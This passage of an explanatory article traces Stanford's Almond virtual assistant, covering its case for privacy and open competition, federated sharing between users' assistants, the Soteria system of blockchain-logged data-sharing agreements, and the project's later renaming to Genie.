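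The lab's privacy argument depended on how people would use assistants in the future. Campagna listed music, news, weather, timers and question answering as the skills a usable version of Almond would need most. An assistant that mostly plays songs collects much less information about its user than one that manages a bank account. Lam expected connected devices, especially in health care, to give assistants much more of this information, and wanted an open system in place before that happened. Linux had succeeded on servers and phones but could not displace Windows on desktop computers, where Windows was already entrenched.

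Lam also saw signs that the market was closing to new competitors. Alexa had 40,000 skills and Google Home a million functions, and neither assistant could use software written for the other. A new competitor would have to persuade all those developers to rewrite their software for its platform. In July 2020 Campagna warned the GNOME conference, a meeting of open-source desktop developers, about a "proprietary platform duopoly".

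More competition would not necessarily bring more privacy, since five assistants funded by advertising could all collect the same data. Lam's slides describe open competition only as a "pre-requisite" to privacy. In its launch announcement on the Stanford HAI website, the lab accepts that some people will gladly give up their data for cheaper devices and free services, but complains that the market offers nothing to everyone else. The lab was therefore arguing for a choice of privacy policies, not for a minimum standard that every assistant would have to meet.

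Thingpedia was supposed to make that choice possible. A developer could describe a service once and make it available to every assistant, including Alexa and Google Assistant. This gave developers a reason to contribute while Almond had few users, but it would also have added skills to the two products the lab wanted to challenge.

### Why sharing had to be convenient

Lam's slides quote Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, as saying that convenience can "make other options unthinkable". Lam thought researchers had paid too little attention to this. After decades of work on distributed systems, the only one that ordinary people used for communication was email, which dates from the early 1970s.

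Sharing is one of the main ways large services keep their users. Friends usually need accounts with the same company to share things, so new users join the service their friends already use. A private assistant that could not share would cut its owner off from them. Almond was supposed to let Alice share her camera with her father without his needing an account with its maker, and also let her set her own conditions.

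But her father would need a compatible assistant. Email is useful because nearly everyone has an address, but the first member of a family to install Almond would have had nobody to share with. She would also have had to connect her accounts and learn what the parser could interpret. One participant in the group's 20-person trial called the concept "totally new and great" but said it had a "high barrier to entry".

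Lam proposed a larger trial of sharing with thousands of high-school and college students, who would also contribute example sentences and Thingpedia entries. The trial could have tested whether whole groups of friends would adopt the system, which a survey of individuals cannot do. The team had already run other research projects with more than 1,500 volunteers from 62 countries.

By 2020 the lab's product plans had moved away from this part of the argument. Campagna told Robino that what would set Almond apart was "really privacy, rather than UX" (user experience), and that the first users would be enthusiasts who cared about privacy. He hoped they would help the project raise money and attract companies. The plan was realistic for a small team, but if Lam was right about convenience, a product that stood out only for its privacy would have trouble reaching people beyond that group.

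### Who can see what

In a federation, people and companies run their own assistants, which communicate through a common protocol. Lam compared DTP with SMTP, the protocol that lets people with different email providers write to each other. Campagna and colleagues designed Almond's dialogue software for an Android phone, a Linux desktop, a home server and a web service with many users. Lam expected companies to offer hosting too, including free services supported by advertising and paid ones with more privacy.

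*Soteria* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which Campagna and Lam co-wrote, classes the 2018 design as "messaging-based". So the assistants sent requests to each other as messages, much as people do in a chat.

If Alice shares her camera with her father in this way, the parties involved learn different things:

| Party | What it can see |
|---|---|
| Whoever runs Alice's assistant | Her logins, her policies, the requests she receives and the data her assistant handles |
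| Her father and whoever runs his assistant | His request and the events he receives, but not her login |
| The camera's maker | Whatever it already collects, and the fact that Alice's account is in use, but not that her father is the one asking |
| A cloud service that translates her sentences | The text of her commands and policies, but not the camera's events |
| Whoever carries the messages | Usually which assistants are in contact, and also what they send if the messages are unencrypted |

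Stanford HAI's announcement gives an example like Alice's and adds, "No third party sees any of the shared data." This is not true if Alice runs her assistant at home but her father uses a free service supported by advertising, because that service receives the events from her camera. Her policy names her father as the requester and does not cover the company that hosts his assistant. Email has the same weakness, because a person who runs her own mail server still sends copies of her messages to other people's providers.

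A federated assistant can also limit what leaves a person's device. Lam planned to use Almond in a Stanford study of how buildings affect the people in them. The researchers wanted to estimate participants' moods from their text messages. Each participant's assistant would analyse the messages and send the researchers only the result.

Translation was harder to keep on the user's own devices. *Almond & Ada* (2019), an announcement by the open-source home automation project Home Assistant, explains that Almond relied by default on a cloud version of LUInet, the lab's neural network for translating sentences, though users could run the network locally instead. The cloud version turned "turn on the lights" into code, and the user's own server worked out which lights the user had and how to control them.

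That division protects simple commands well, since a command about lights reveals little when almost everyone has them, but it protects policies less well. A full sentence stating Alice's policy would reveal a family relationship, a camera and something about when the house is empty. Anyone who set such a policy through the cloud version would have sent all this to the service before the policy took effect.

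Almond handled only text, so Home Assistant started a companion project, Ada, to provide the voice interface. For people who did not want to set up their own speech recognition, Home Assistant's commercial partner, Nabu Casa, offered a service that ran on Microsoft's cloud. Home Assistant defended the compromise by arguing that privacy should not be only for people who could afford a large server. Control of the home and its data stayed local, and other parts could become local as hardware improved.

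Almond's training gave it a clearer privacy advantage. According to Campagna, commercial providers continuously collected their users' conversations and had contractors listen to and label them. The lab greatly reduced the need for this by generating training sentences. It still collected some user data, since the 2017 version of Thingpedia stored users' anonymised commands for training and for suggestions to other people.

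Someone who does not want to run a server has to trust a host. Campagna argued that free software cannot abuse its users' trust, because anybody can inspect the code and remove whatever invades their privacy. This argument holds for a copy that Alice installs herself. If a company runs Almond for her, she can read the published code but cannot check that the company is running it. Her protection is that she can move to another host, the kind of choice the lab wanted people to have. Many people would probably not switch, since most leave their email to a large company even though anyone may run a mail server.

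### Data that companies already hold

Even if Alice runs everything at home, the camera's maker still has its own records, and her hospital has her medical history. European data protection law gives people a right to obtain their data and take it elsewhere. Lam expected this right to help Almond connect to more services, though taking a copy does not delete the original.

Lam's proposal therefore included a second kind of permission, for companies that pass personal data to others. The person and the company would agree on a contract in ThingTalk. A blockchain, a record that many organisations share and can add to but not rewrite, would log the contracts and every transfer of data. The abstract of the project's National Science Foundation award, reproduced in the research grant database Grantome, also includes these contracts and records.

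Lam gave the example of a patient who arrives unconscious at an emergency room, having agreed in advance that any emergency room may read his records. The staff use the blockchain to find his contract and learn which hospitals to ask. They have to declare an emergency to get the records, and because nobody can delete the declaration, they can be held to account if it was false.

Researchers at Stanford, National Taiwan University and HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company, went on to build a system of this kind. In Soteria, the contracts are called executable sharing agreements. Fu and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is willing to share some of his health record with a medical centre:

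`γ = "Bob", r = "Stanford Medical Center" ∧ p = research : [age, ethnicity, PSA] of EHR, PSA ≥ 2`

Here `γ` is the person the data describes, `r` is the requester, `p` is the purpose and `EHR` is the electronic health record. PSA is a protein doctors measure in men to look for prostate disease. Bob lets the centre read his age, ethnicity and PSA level for research if the level is at least 2. He does not share his name.

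All access to the company's database must go through Soteria, which rewrites each query to fit the agreements. If the centre asks for the names, ages and PSA levels of all patients over 60, Soteria removes the names and adds the conditions patients have set for sharing their data. Bob's data then appears only if he is over 60 and his PSA level is at least 2. Alice's assistant narrows her father's request similarly, but the company runs Soteria, and one query can cover thousands of people.

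Soteria then records the final query, the requester and the purpose in a private log. It puts only a hash of each entry on the blockchain. The hash is a short code that changes if anybody alters the entry. The agreements stay off the blockchain because they can reveal personal information. Bob's mention of PSA, for instance, suggests that he is a man. In a dispute, an auditor can obtain the full log, compare it with the hashes and use an SMT solver to check that each query complied with the agreements in force at the time. The blockchain permanently records the order of events, so a company cannot pretend that it read Bob's data before he withdrew his consent.

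Lam's proposal had named Stellar as the blockchain method. David Mazières, one of the proposal's Stanford researchers, had designed Stellar's consensus protocol. Fu and colleagues compared Stellar with another protocol, Tendermint, on four computers and chose Tendermint. At its best, Tendermint processed about 490 transactions a second with a delay of 5 seconds, compared with about 350 a second and 10 seconds for Stellar.

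Fu and colleagues report that they deployed Soteria at a hospital chain and were experimenting with a news aggregator. They measured its speed using artificial transactions, so the results do not show whether patients understood the agreements or wrote any of their own.

Soteria also gives Bob weaker protection than Alice has, because her own assistant enforces her policy, while he has to rely on the hospital to send every query through the system. An employee who copied the database without going through Soteria would leave no entry in the log. Soteria also depends on other software to establish who is asking and why. If a researcher obtains Bob's data for a study and then uses it for marketing, the log can help prove the breach but cannot prevent it.

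### From Almond to Genie

The Open Virtual Assistant Lab opened in September 2019 with three aims: to protect privacy, to create a single, shared repository of skills, and to help smaller developers build their own language interfaces. Two months later, Home Assistant added support for Almond so that people could type commands to their home devices. Home Assistant admitted that Almond was not yet as good as Alexa or Google's assistant, but considered openness and privacy more important. The integration did not include a way to share control of one's home with others.

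The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation then gave the lab a grant to turn the prototype into a product, which Campagna hoped to release in 2021. "We see ourselves as the new Firefox," Lam told Stanford HAI, referring to the open-source browser that competed with Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Campagna said the lab would try to keep supporting users' own programs. When Robino asked about access control, Campagna described the distributed assistant as a research prototype meant to show how useful natural-language permissions could be. He thought businesses might use them too, and gave the work with HTC as an example.

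In November 2021 the lab renamed Almond "Genie", after the toolkit it used to train its parsers. According to *Open-Source Virtual Assistant Almond Renamed Genie* (2021), the change accompanied plans for a commercial product. That December, Home Assistant's *Demo* presented Genie as Almond's successor and said Stanford was preparing it for general use.

The software changed along with the name. According to the release notes on Flathub, a catalogue of Linux applications, the Genie Toolkit replaced both Almond's dialogue agent and ThingEngine, which had been part of the project since 2015. The new version could hold a conversation over several turns. It is unclear whether the lab rebuilt sharing between users on the new engine, and none of the announcements of Genie promoted it.

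Home Assistant later developed its own assistant, Assist, which Frenck (2023) announced in *2023.2*. Assist worked in 22 languages and recognised sentences contributed by 112 volunteers. Home Assistant turned it on by default, so users no longer needed Almond or Genie for simple commands. The same release included an experimental link to OpenAI's GPT-3, which could chat but could not control anything in the home. Lam's lab also turned to large language models, with projects such as WikiChat, a chatbot that checks its answers against Wikipedia.

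When Ecosyste.ms checked the public ThingTalk code in March 2025, nobody had changed it since June 2023. The code is open source, so a developer could still use it to build a federated assistant in 2026, but they would also have to update any Thingpedia entries that no longer work because companies have changed their interfaces.
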